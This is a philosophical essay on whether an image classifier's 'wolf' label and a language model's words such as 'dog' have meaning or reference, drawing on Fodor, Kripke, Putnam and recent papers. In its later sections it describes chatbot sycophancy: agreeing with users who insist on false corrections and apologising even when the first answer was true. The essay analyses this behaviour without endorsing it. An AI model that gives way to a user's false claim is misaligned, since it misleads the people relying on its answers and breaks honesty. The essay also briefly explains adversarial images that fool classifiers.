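| What "wolf" means | "Wolf" for a husky in snow | "Husky" for a wolf without snow |
|---|---|---|
| Snow, because the label tracks snow | Correct | Correct, if "husky" means no snow |
| Wolves, because annotators and users mean wolves | Mistaken | Mistaken |
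| Wolves, because people trained the system to detect them | Mistaken | Mistaken |
| Nothing | Neither true nor false, but misleading | Neither true nor false, but misleading |

The philosopher Rémy Demichelis gives the first answer in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2024), where he says we should not be surprised to discover that "wolf" designates snow for such a system. He compares the system to a linguist imagined by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. The linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing to a rabbit, and cannot tell whether the word means the rabbit, its ears or something else. But this comparison doesn't favour snow, because if the training pictures leave the reference of "wolf" open, the word could refer to either wolves or snow.

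There is a stronger case that "wolf" means snow if a label means whatever reliably causes it. On this view, all ten of the classifier's answers were correct, and the students who distrusted it had misunderstood its answers.

If a label means whatever reliably triggers it, no reliable response can be a misclassification. If white sand also triggered "wolf", the label would also mean white sand, and calling a beach "wolf" would be correct. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because the label ends up meaning "snow or white sand or anything else that has this effect". Even "snow" may be too specific, since a light background at the bottom of the picture was enough for the classifier. Its label would then mean something like "picture with a light bottom".

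Fodor's test, which philosophers call asymmetric dependence, offers a way to tell mistaken uses of a word from correct ones. Foxes at dusk prompt the word "dog" only because dogs do, but dogs would prompt it even if foxes didn't, so calling a fox a dog is a mistake.

We can apply Fodor's test to the snow classifier by imagining changes to its weights. If snow no longer raised the score for "wolf", wolves in snow would lose the label, because only the snow had raised their score. If wolves themselves had no effect on the score, snowy pictures would still get the label. So the connection between wolves and the label depends on the connection between snow and the label, and not the other way round. This counts against the view that the label means wolves. It doesn't quite establish that the label means snow either, because snow affects the score only by making the bottom of the picture light.

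Someone who thinks the label means wolves could appeal to the classifier's training history instead. Snow triggers "wolf" only because people labelled pictures of wolves, and if those pictures had contained no snow, training would have had to connect the label with something else about the wolves. On this account, the label's connection to snow depends on its connection to wolves, which reverses the dependence. But Fodor's theory is about what would cause the label now, not how the connection arose, so the reply amounts to a different theory.

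The test gives a less clear result for a current model that usually recognises a wolf on a plain background. Wolves can trigger its label without snow, so their connection with the label does not depend on snow. But snow might still raise the label's score a little even if wolves no longer did. Neither connection would then depend on the other, and the theory would not determine which one gives the label its meaning.

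### Looking outside the network

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) deny that the computation inside a neural network determines what its outputs mean. Cappelen has also argued, together with Deutsch, that people can share a word without deferring.

They compare a network with a short program that tests for prime numbers. The program divides a number by each smaller number from 2 upwards, and prints that the number is prime if none of them divides it exactly. A prime is a number with no such divisor, so the computation explains why the output means that the number is prime. The weights in a large network don't explain the meaning of its output in this way. Some people conclude that the output means nothing, and others that it means a property too complicated for anyone to put into words. Others hope that better tools will reveal the meaning inside the network.

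Cappelen and Dever think all three groups are looking in the wrong place. Studying a banknote's molecules would reveal little about what makes it valuable, because its value depends on how people use it. Cappelen and Dever argue that meaning is similar, for people as well as for machines. A human brain is also a network too complicated to read meanings from, and externalists explain what a person means partly by that person's surroundings and society.

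On this view, the explanations in the husky and wolf experiment showed how the classifier chose its label, not what the label meant. In Johnston and Leslie's terms, they revealed something like a psi-concept. Looking inside a network can also reveal more than one candidate for what determines the label's meaning. Bersch and colleagues examined one model and found that it sometimes gave the wrong answer even when many separate patches of the picture favoured the right object. If the patches respond to the wolf but the final label depends on the snow, we still have to decide which of the two matters for meaning.

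Cappelen and Dever allow that a network's internal states help fix what its labels mean. They need to, because if people trained a network on thousands of wolves but it went on giving labels at random, it would be odd to say that its label "wolf" meant wolves. They say that outputs gain content after some indefinite number of training rounds, which leaves it unclear how much a network must learn first.

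### Wolves, because people mean wolves

The simplest reason to say the label means wolves is that "wolf" is an English word. A "Wolves" sign at a zoo means wolves even if a keeper hangs it on the wrong enclosure. Annotators attached the word "wolf" to pictures of wolves, and users read it in its ordinary sense.

One objection is that this explains what the word means to people without giving the classifier any content of its own. Suppose its developers swapped the two words on the display, so that snowy pictures got "husky". The weights would stay the same, but the output that used to mean "wolf" would now mean "husky". This is a problem for anyone who thinks the classifier itself represents wolves, but not for someone who treats it like a sign, whose meaning also changes when it is repainted.

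The label's meaning also depends on whether we go by what the annotators meant or by what the pictures they labelled "wolf" have in common. Cappelen and Dever raise this problem with an imaginary program called SmartCredit, which judges whether borrowers are high risk. A programmer called Pat labels the training cases and wrongly labels three people "high risk". The people with that label then have in common only that each is either high risk or one of those three. Similarly, if an annotator mistakes three huskies for wolves, the pictures labelled "wolf" have in common only that each shows either a wolf or one of those three huskies.

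The 20 photographs from 2016 make this problem worse because their labels were all correct. Every animal labelled "wolf" was a wolf in front of snow, so we cannot tell from what the pictures had in common whether "wolf" meant wolves, snow, or wolves in snow. The annotator's intention can settle the question if she meant to record the animal. But then the meaning of the classifier's label depends on what her word "wolf" applies to, and any uncertainty about her word is also uncertainty about the label.

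### Wolves, because training gave it that job

Another argument that the label means wolves starts from the classifier's purpose. The function of a heart is to pump blood, and a heart that pumps badly still has that function. Some philosophers similarly hold that a state represents what it has the function of detecting. For animals, the function comes from natural selection. Cats that could recognise birds ate better and had more kittens, so the state that helps a cat catch birds represents birds, even when a falling leaf sets it off.

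Training resembles selection because it keeps changes that reduce error. If training gave the classifier the function of detecting wolves, the classifier failed at that function when it labelled a husky in snow a wolf. Unlike the simple tracking view, this account allows a system to make the same mistake reliably.

Fodor objected that functions do not settle content precisely enough. A frog that snaps at flies may have the function of detecting flies, or of detecting small, dark, flying things. If all the small, dark, flying things around it are flies, natural selection does not determine which function it has. The snow classifier is a harder case because, in its training pictures, responding to snow reduced error as much as responding to wolves would have, and training produced the response to snow.

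The designers' purpose could decide whether the label means "wolf" or "snow". A company that sells a wolf detector wants it to detect wolves, whatever cues it uses. But Ribeiro and colleagues wanted their classifier to rely on snow. One could call it a disguised snow detector or a deliberately bad wolf detector. The second description fits the experiment better, because they asked the students whether the classifier would work in the real world, meaning on wolves and huskies.

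Cappelen and Dever attribute the meaning of a classifier's output to both its training and its function. They start from Kripke's account of names, but a classifier never names anything or intends to keep a word's reference, so they look for something in its history that plays a similar role. They propose that scoring the system against people's labels connects its output with a property such as being high risk.

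This does not yet explain how SmartCredit applies that property to Lucie, an imaginary mortgage applicant, which philosophers call predicating the property of her. Cappelen and Dever suggest that an act counts as predication because its function is to produce judgements that guide action. They discuss the philosopher Peter Hanks's example of wasps trained with sugar to fly towards the smell of the explosive TNT. Hanks holds that a wasp predicates that smell of an object when it flies to it. When a classifier labels a photograph "wolf", its output may similarly have the function of leading a farmer to judge that the animal is a wolf and bring in his sheep. Cappelen and Dever leave open whether this function comes from the designers, from something like the system's own survival, or from people and machines working together.

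Training and the annotators' intentions may not always give a label the same meaning. Cappelen and Dever describe a program that learns to predict which borrowers will fail to repay a loan. When the bank starts scoring the program by how much money its errors cost, it makes more errors about repayment but fewer expensive ones. They suggest that its output may now be about costly failures to repay, in which case it isn't making more errors. Similarly, a farmer's classifier might be retrained with a much higher penalty for missing a wolf than for a false alarm, and start calling more huskies "wolf". If the annotators' intentions fix the label's meaning, the classifier now makes more mistakes. If the scoring fixes it, "wolf" may have come to mean something like "animal that might be a wolf", and many of the huskies are labelled correctly.

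Cappelen and Dever propose choosing whichever of these theories gives the system's interpreters the most knowledge, a principle they adapt from the philosopher Timothy Williamson. For the snow classifier, the principle seems to support the wrong answer, because a person who reads "wolf" as "snow" will usually learn something true, while a person who reads it as "wolf" will be right only when wolves and snow happen to go together.

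They could reply that the principle selects a general theory, not a separate interpretation for each machine. Most classifiers trained on labelled pictures of wolves probably respond largely to wolves, so reading their labels as meaning "wolf" gives people more knowledge overall. This is reasonable, but it makes the meaning of one classifier's label depend on how well other classifiers work.

### No meaning at all

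A classifier's labels may have no content. People say that a calculator "says" that 87 × 9 = 783, but few think it has asserted anything. Cappelen and Dever give this position to Alfred, an imaginary AI researcher, and do not claim to refute him. They answer that we attribute content to people because it helps us make sense of their complicated behaviour, and that advanced AI systems behave in complicated ways too. This reason is weak for the snow classifier, because once we know that it responds to light backgrounds, we can predict its answers without supposing that they mean anything.

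Alfred can still explain what is wrong with the classifier. It misleads people who rely on it, as a stopped clock does without having any beliefs about the time. He denies only that the classifier means anything by the word on the screen, and can accept that the word means wolves to the people who read it.

A more developed version of this position treats the output simply as evidence, as smoke is evidence of fire. Cappelen and Dever discuss it using a network that makes a light blink when it receives a picture of a stop sign. They object that we may not be entitled to call the network a stop sign detector, because all we know is that it responds to some complicated property of pictures, which they call S. Most of the training pictures of stop signs had S and most of the other training pictures did not, but this may not be true of new pictures.

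Adversarial images show that the worry is real. These are pictures that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier fail, for example with a few bits of coloured tape on the object or changes too faint for people to see. A person still recognises the stop sign, but the device's light no longer blinks. Cappelen and Dever point out that we can call this a misclassification only if the device was a stop sign detector to begin with. They conjecture that anyone who could explain what makes it reliable evidence of stop signs would be close to a theory of content.

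However, developers can also test a network on photographs that weren't in its training set, and good results are a reason to expect S and stop signs to go together in similar conditions. Adversarial images show that the network is reliable only in some conditions, but the same is true of a thermometer, which gives the wrong temperature for a room if someone puts it on a radiator. Testing can also show that a device is poor evidence, as the 60 further photographs did for the snow classifier, and neither kind of result requires the output to mean anything.

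Cappelen and Dever's other argument is stronger, though it applies better to loan decisions than to labelling wolves. If a bank rejects Lucie's loan application because SmartCredit rated her high risk, she is entitled to a justification, and a justification has to support some claim. Someone who takes Alfred's side could answer that the bank makes the claim, using the program's output as evidence. That makes the bank responsible, but it does not help Lucie if nobody there knows what the output is evidence of.

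### The classifier and Ms. S

The snow classifier and Ms. S both apply a term by surface features, and a zoologist would say that both misname some animals. But Ms. S learned a public word from other people. She can use it to agree or disagree with them, and she may intend to use it as they do even if she rejects an expert's correction. The classifier has no such intentions. It is connected to the public word "wolf" through the people who labelled its pictures.

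Ms. S can also discover her mistakes without anyone's help. She would stop calling the disguised squirrel a dog when the rain washed off its dye, which is why her word does not apply to everything that passes her tests. The snow classifier cannot examine an animal from another side or look again after the snow melts. While its weights are fixed, it always gives the same picture the same label. If we consider the classifier alone, little distinguishes being a "wolf" from passing its test.

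When a developer finds a husky that the classifier has labelled "wolf", she can add the picture to the training set with the right label and retrain the classifier. This may or may not count as deference to her, but the classifier does not accept or reject her correction as a speaker would. Ms. S could hear the same correction and reply that she uses the word in her own sense. If the classifier still labelled the husky "wolf" after retraining, the developer would conclude only that it needed more pictures.

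## Whether a language model can mean dogs by "dog"

A language model is a neural network that learns to continue text. Software divides the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the model estimates how likely each possible token is to come next, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the actual next token. A chatbot is usually a language model with further training in answering people.

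The husky and wolf classifier could output only two labels, but a language model can write that dogs bark, that they descend from wolves, and that a limping dog should see a vet. We can ask whether "dog" in these sentences refers to dogs. Even if it does, it would not follow that the model understands its sentences or is conscious. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, also set aside whether the model itself refers to anything and ask only about its words.

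### Learning from strings alone

Suppose ants leave a trail in the sand that happens to look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts the same sentence to a friend. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that the ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about Peano, because it was Gödel who proved this.

Some sceptics think that a language model is like the ants. Their argument has four steps:

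1. A model that learns only from text receives nothing but strings of symbols.
2. The way symbols are arranged does not determine what they refer to.
3. So nothing the model receives connects its word "dog" with dogs.
4. Therefore, its word "dog" does not refer to dogs.

In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a language model cannot learn meaning from linguistic forms alone. They take meaning to be a relation between those forms and what people intend to communicate with them, as Millière and Buckner (2024) explain in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*. Their argument is about learning, and a model that fails to learn what "dog" refers to might still produce a word that refers to dogs, just as Putnam could use "elm" to refer to elms without being able to pick one out.

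One reply is that meaning may not require reference. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill hold that a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts, which a model can learn from text. But these relations do not determine what "dog" applies to. People on Earth and Twin Earth draw the same inferences from "water", but the word applies to a different liquid on each planet.

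Many current models also take images, so step 1 isn't true of them. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) holds that text-only models obviously lack reference, but that models could ground their words in other data, such as pictures. A model that learns from captioned photographs of dogs is connected to dogs by more than sentences. But pictures may not determine which animals its word applies to. The snow classifier learned from correctly labelled photographs of wolves, and these left open whether its label meant wolves or snow. Photographs also give a model much the same evidence that Ms. S gets by looking, and that evidence doesn't distinguish dogs from wolves.

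A model that searches the web mostly receives more strings, so web search doesn't answer the argument by itself. But it does let the model's statements about an animal depend on someone who has examined it. If a ranger reports online that the animal in a park is a wolf, and the model repeats this, its statement depends on the wolf through her. The same is true of a person who reads her report at home, and we would not normally doubt that his word "wolf" refers to wolves.

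### Strings with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen reject step 3 even for a model that learns only from text. That text was written by people who used "dog" to talk about dogs, and it has that history even if the model has no access to it.

A speaker can refer to someone while knowing almost nothing about him. Suppose Luke's only information about Peano comes from one sentence he has read, which says falsely that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Luke couldn't distinguish Peano from Gödel, but his message is still about Peano. A description theorist might suggest that Luke can at least infer that people of the time called the man "Peano". Mandelkern and Linzen, following Kripke, answer that this could be false too. Both men might have gone by "Georg Kreisel" during their lives and received their present names later, and Luke would still be referring to Peano.

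Suppose a model learns from the same sentence and then produces it. The model has at least as much information about Peano as Luke does. Mandelkern and Linzen think Luke's word refers because he belongs to a community whose use of "Peano" leads back to Peano, so the central question is whether the model belongs to that community too. They do not claim to settle this, but they note in favour of membership that models converse in fairly ordinary ways, and they consider two reasons for doubt.

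A member of the community may have to draw some of the usual inferences, for example from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree". That requirement seems unlikely to exclude language models, since they learn relations among words better than anything else.

The other is that a speaker may need an intention. Mandelkern and Linzen find it more plausible that this is an implicit intention to use a word in line with its history in the community than an explicit thought about linguistic communities, which young children do not have. It also can't be an intention to refer to whoever fits the speaker's beliefs, because Luke's beliefs fit Gödel. Luke has the implicit intention and the ants do not. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model could have it.

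The last example is Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates only through a text screen. He learns to send messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would accept that he can refer to Peano. This is good evidence that isolation from the world does not prevent reference. It is weaker evidence that language models can refer, because Izzy is a human who wants to get out, and we readily assume he intends to use words as the people he writes to do.

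If a model does belong to the community, its word "dog" applies to whatever the community's word applies to. But its training text comes from many communities, and Mandelkern and Linzen accept that this could make its reference rather indeterminate, as can happen on a smaller scale with people. If a model is trained on text by farmers, conservationists and zoologists, it may be unsettled whether its word "dog" applies to dingoes, but these groups agree that a wild wolf in Norway is not a dog.

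### Water and oxygen

Ostertag (2025) argues in *Language Models and Externalism* that a word's history does not generally explain why it refers to one thing rather than another. He calls the view that history alone grounds reference "naïve externalism". He says Mandelkern and Linzen do not explicitly endorse this view but treat it as a promising way to show that models' words refer.

His argument relies on contrastive explanation, the idea that explaining why something happened means explaining why it happened instead of something else. A good explanation must therefore cite a difference between the two cases. In his example, only people with untreated syphilis can develop paresis, and only one in ten of them does. If John had untreated syphilis and José and Maryan did not, his untreated syphilis explains why he developed paresis and they didn't, but not why he developed it when another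 untreated patient did not.

History can explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not to XYZ, because H₂O was present when people on Earth used the word and XYZ wasn't. But it can't explain why the word doesn't refer to oxygen, since water contains oxygen and so oxygen was present too.

Ostertag considers several repairs. Tracing the use of "water" back to H₂O doesn't help, because it traces back to oxygen as well. Deference to chemists doesn't limit the word to pure samples of H₂O, because chemists also ask for glasses of drinking water, which is not pure. If speakers defer only to what chemists say in scientific exchanges, naïve externalists have to explain how speakers pick out those exchanges, and they have ruled out appealing to beliefs or powers of discrimination. Even in the laboratory, a chemist who wants warm water for a bath means something less exact than one who is studying isotopes.

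The qua-problem arises again for "dog", since the presence of dogs in the word's history cannot explain why it refers to dogs and not to mammals. A fuller history would include occasions when people refused to call a cat a "dog". That would rule out mammals in general, but it would also bring in people's ability to tell dogs from cats.

An externalist can accept this and still hold that a model's words refer, because the people who gave "dog" its reference may have needed abilities that later users do not. Luke takes over a name whose reference is already settled, so he does not have to explain why "Peano" names Peano and not Peano's beard. If a model can take over words in the same way, Ostertag's argument about oxygen shows that the history of English is more complicated than naïve externalism allows, but not that the model's words fail to refer.

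Ostertag's other objection is that, on Kripke's view, a speaker must intend to keep a word's reference, and so must a model. He accepts that nothing in principle prevents a model's words from referring if models can have such intentions or if reference does not depend on deference, but he doubts that either condition holds. Cappelen and Deutsch, who invented Alfred the Anarchist, argue that reference does not depend on deference. The dispute about models therefore depends on the earlier one about whether people need to defer.

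### People refer, words do not

In *On the referential capacity of language models*, Baggio and Murphy agree that reference matters. If "Peano" in a model's biography of Peano did not refer to anyone, nobody could say that the biography contained false statements about him. They also accept that Mandelkern and Linzen's reasoning works for proper names and natural-kind terms, if causal theories of reference work for these at all.

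One objection to the argument from a word's history is that it covers only a small part of language. The history of "Peano" starts with a man, but there is no such object at the start of the history of "democracy" or "love". It is also unclear what "here" refers to when a model produces it, since the model may not be anywhere in particular. These cases limit how far the argument extends, but "dog" is one of the words it is most likely to work for.

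Baggio and Murphy's deeper objection is that people, not words, refer to things, by using words together with their intentions and mental models of the world. On this internalist view, a word is more like an instruction to the brain systems that handle thought and planning, and people communicate because their individual languages overlap enough. The word "lion" refers to nothing by itself, although someone can use "that lion" to refer to an animal. Baggio and Murphy conclude that neither language models nor their words can refer.

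If they are right, neither Luke's words nor the model's refer, but Luke, unlike the model, has the mind and intentions needed to refer with his words. They also appeal to meta-internalism, and think models lack the kinds of cognitive systems that could determine how a word refers.

One of their examples supports the other side. They imagine a model that learned only from photographs of ant trails that accidentally spelled English sentences. They think it obvious that its output would have no significance for the theory of reference, even if the model was as fluent as one trained on Wikipedia. Mandelkern and Linzen can agree that its words would not refer, because no one had used the trails to talk about anything. The model trained on Wikipedia would have learned from sentences that people had used that way.

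Baggio and Murphy also suggest a compromise. A model's summary of research on electrons could be about electrons, in the sense that the same text would be about electrons if a person had written it, even if neither the model nor its words refer to them. People could then check the summary for mistakes. Similarly, a model's sentence could be wrong about dogs by the standards of English. The compromise preserves most of what users want from reference, but it relies on the same facts about human usage that Mandelkern and Linzen think give the model's words their reference.

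### No intention, no meaning

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a speaker's words have literal meaning only if she has certain intentions, and that language models do not have these intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye start with ambiguous words. Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." It is a piece of sports equipment, and everyone else can see this and assumes she means the equipment. Most people would still judge that she said something false, which suggests that her intention determined what "bat" meant. The problem extends beyond ambiguous words, because any set of sounds or marks could belong to countless possible languages. They conclude that speakers need intentions and beliefs to connect their words with the conventions of one language.

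Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject what they call weak deference, the view that someone's word gets its usual meaning simply because she acquired it from a community that uses it that way. In Kripke's example, someone who names a pet aardvark "Napoleon" also acquired the name from other people, but did not borrow its reference. They argue that borrowing requires an intention to defer. This intention can be implicit, and they think it consists in having a concept that one got from others and that explains how one uses the word.

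They give several reasons for denying that models have implicit intentions of this kind. Tokens often don't match units of meaning. The software gives "bat" the same code whether the text is about caves or cricket. And training rewards a model for predicting tokens, so if it has any implicit intentions, they are intentions to predict tokens.

The point about "bat" is weaker than it looks, because the code for the word is the same only at the start of processing. As Millière and Buckner explain, current networks process each word in relation to the words around it, whereas some older ones represented "bank" the same way whether it meant the side of a river or a place to keep money. A current model can represent "bat" differently in a sentence about caves and in one about cricket. This is not an intention, but it removes one reason for thinking that models could not have intentions.

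Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people learn a great deal from models. They explain this by saying that readers pretend, often without noticing, that a competent speaker of English wrote the text. They call the resulting meaning "ersatz". If a model answers a question about flying mammals by mentioning bats, the reader assumes the word means the animals, because otherwise the answer would be useless.

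Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald have suggested that a model's output may instead have derived meaning, somewhat as a photocopy of a book does. They think this is possible because models are sensitive to whether text is intelligible. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply by imagining a community whose sentences have the same forms as ours but wildly different meanings. A model trained on that community's texts would have the same weights and output as one trained on ours, so it can't be sensitive to meaning. This is a fair objection to the claim about sensitivity, but it doesn't count against Mandelkern and Linzen, because externalists already accept, from Twin Earth, that speakers who are alike inside can refer to different things.

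### Other ways to inherit a reference

Koch (2025), in *Babbling stochastic parrots?*, defends a stronger claim than Mandelkern and Linzen do. He argues that training preserves reference, so models can inherit it from their training data, at least for names and what he calls paradigm terms. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, replies that this strategy is needlessly controversial.

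*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that any chain of communication connects a model's names with people's uses of them, but holds that the model's sentences can still be true or false. As the subtitle suggests, the intentions behind the system's design explain this. This is like saying that the snow classifier's label means wolves because its developers meant it to be read as English. This explanation works best for a word such as "dog", which designers expect users to read in the ordinary way.

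Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, starts from the point that we cannot look inside other people's minds, so we judge what they refer to by whether they use a word appropriately, draw distinctions, keep to the topic and accept corrections. Rhee concludes that models may have a limited form of reference that derives from human language, without referring as people do. But these signs may be evidence of reference without being what reference consists in. Ms. S, for example, doesn't accept corrections from zoologists, yet her word "dog" still refers to something.

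Rhee also describes a theory by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière that requires more than inherited words. On this theory, a model's internal states must carry information about the world, and training must have selected them for doing so, but the model doesn't need direct contact with the world. Millière and Buckner report the suggestion that human feedback can provide the right kind of selection. People rate a model's answers, and further training makes highly rated answers more likely. This gives training a standard beyond matching text if raters prefer answers that are true of dogs, but it may not if they prefer answers that merely sound right.

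### Does a model defer?

Several of these arguments depend on whether a model defers. People who are not experts can share the experts' concepts because they defer to the way experts use words. Millière and Buckner describe a proposal, which they credit to the philosopher Patrick Butlin, that a model defers in the relevant sense simply by adjusting its use of words to the human usage in its training text.

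A model does adjust its use of words in training, but only to match what people wrote. Suppose its training text includes 1,000 captions of wolf photographs, of which 970 use "wolf" and 30 mistakenly use "dog", and nothing else in the text separates the two groups. The usual measure of training error is lowest when the model's probabilities match these frequencies, so a perfectly trained model would give "dog" a probability of 3% in such captions. The model would learn from the 30 mistaken captions in the same way as from the rest, whereas Mr. G would drop them as soon as a zoologist objected.

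Ms. S's case is a more serious difficulty, because she also adjusted her use of "dog" to other people's when she learned the word as a child. If that were enough for deference, she would defer as much as Mr. G does, and there would be no difference between them to explain. Correction in training may connect a model's words with a community, as learning from her parents connected Ms. S's words with English, but it isn't the disposition that distinguishes Mr. G from her.

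Mandelkern and Linzen note that Butlin applied his argument only to chatbots, not to language models in general. He thinks a model that only continues text has no function that concerns things outside language, whereas a medical chatbot has the function of diagnosing patients. He also describes deference as being ready to change how one uses a word to follow expert usage. In his example, a chatbot that calls a pen mark on someone's skin a "tattoo" should change how it uses the word after the user corrects it.

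This correction happens within a conversation and works differently from training. The chatbot's input includes the conversation so far, so the correction affects what it writes next without changing its weights. It may repeat the mistake in a new conversation unless the system has kept a record. Forgetting alone does not distinguish the chatbot from Mr. G. Even if he forgot every correction overnight, he could still be disposed to accept each one when he heard it.

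The more important difference is that Mr. G accepts correction from experts. Chatbots tend to agree with users who are wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. If a chatbot calls a terrier a "dog" and then agrees with a user who insists that the animal is a wolf, it is giving way to the user rather than treating zoologists as the authority. Even when a model accepts a correct answer, its deference may be epistemic at most.

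The third possibility is an intention to use words as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model could have one, while Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny it. Millière and Buckner doubt that models have stable intentions to communicate, because a prompt can make the same model answer as a bird scientist or as a conspiracy theorist who says that birds are robots. Someone could also prompt a model to play Ms. S and reject every correction, and it would be hard to say whether the disposition to defer belonged to the model or to the character. Baggio and Murphy suggest that if either the model or its characters belong to our linguistic community, it is the characters.

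Mr. G has a standing disposition to defer semantically to experts. This doesn't require an explicit intention, though an implicit intention would help explain why his deference is semantic. Chatbots clearly revise their answers within a conversation, but this doesn't show that they defer to experts in particular, or that any deference is semantic.

In 2024, Millière and Buckner called for more sustained experiments on whether models meet Putnam's and Kripke's conditions for deferring to other speakers. As in a test with people, an experimenter could first state every relevant fact about an animal and then compare how the model responds to corrections from experts and non-experts. Some of the corrections should be false, to show whether the model simply agrees with whoever corrects it.

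Models can also influence how people use words. *Technohybridism* (2026) examines how a community's use of words changes once it includes models' output. If chatbots regularly called wolves "dogs" and people copied them, the ordinary word might eventually cover wolves, as Thuns thinks "whale" would have covered the fishers' whale-like fish. A model that deferred to common usage would then be following a change that models had caused.

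### A wolf in a photograph

Suppose a user shows a chatbot a photograph of a wolf, and the chatbot writes, "The animal in the photograph is a dog." The user says that she is a zoologist and that the animal is a grey wolf. The chatbot agrees that it made a mistake. Whether its first statement was false depends on what, if anything, its word "dog" applied to.

| View | Was the first statement false? | Does it matter that the chatbot accepted the correction? |
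|---|---|---|
| A model that learns only from strings cannot refer | Neither true nor false for a text-only model reading a written description; unsettled for one that learned from pictures | No |
| Belonging to the community that uses the word is enough | Yes, if the chatbot belongs to it | No |
| A speaker must also intend to keep the word's reference | Yes, if the chatbot has that intention; otherwise its word has not borrowed a reference | Only as evidence of the intention |
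| People refer and words do not | Its word did not refer, but people can judge the statement wrong about dogs by the standards of English | No |
| Words without the right intentions have no meaning | No, although a reader will give it a meaning on which it is false | No |
| A chatbot shares experts' concepts by being ready to follow their usage | Yes, if its job concerns animals and it is ready to follow zoologists | Yes, as a sign of that readiness |
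| Deference distinguishes Mr. G's meaning from Ms. S's | Yes, if its deference to experts is semantic | Yes, as a sign of that deference |

None of these views makes the first statement true. It could be true if the chatbot's "dog" also applied to wolves, as Ms. S's may, but this is less plausible for the chatbot. Ms. S has only looks, smell and parentage to go by, while a chatbot trained on ordinary English text can usually explain that wolves and dogs are different animals. When it calls the wolf a "dog", it contradicts what it would write about wolves elsewhere. This suggests that it has misidentified the animal in the picture, not that it uses "dog" in a sense of its own.

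The chatbot's apology adds little evidence about what it means by "dog". If the photograph had shown a German shepherd and the user had wrongly insisted that it was a wolf, a sycophantic chatbot would have apologised in the same way, even though its first answer, "dog", was true. If its willingness to agree fixed what "dog" meant, the user could have made that true answer false just by objecting.

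What a chatbot means by "dog" also does not seem to depend on how someone has asked it to behave. Suppose two users show the same chatbot the same photograph of a wolf, and one of them has told it beforehand never to accept a correction. It calls the wolf a "dog" in both conversations, and when both users correct it, it takes the answer back only for the user who gave no such instruction. If deference fixed its meaning, the answer it stood by might be true and the other false. It is more plausible that both answers are false, if they mean anything at all, because both use the English word "dog", which English speakers do not apply to wild wolves.
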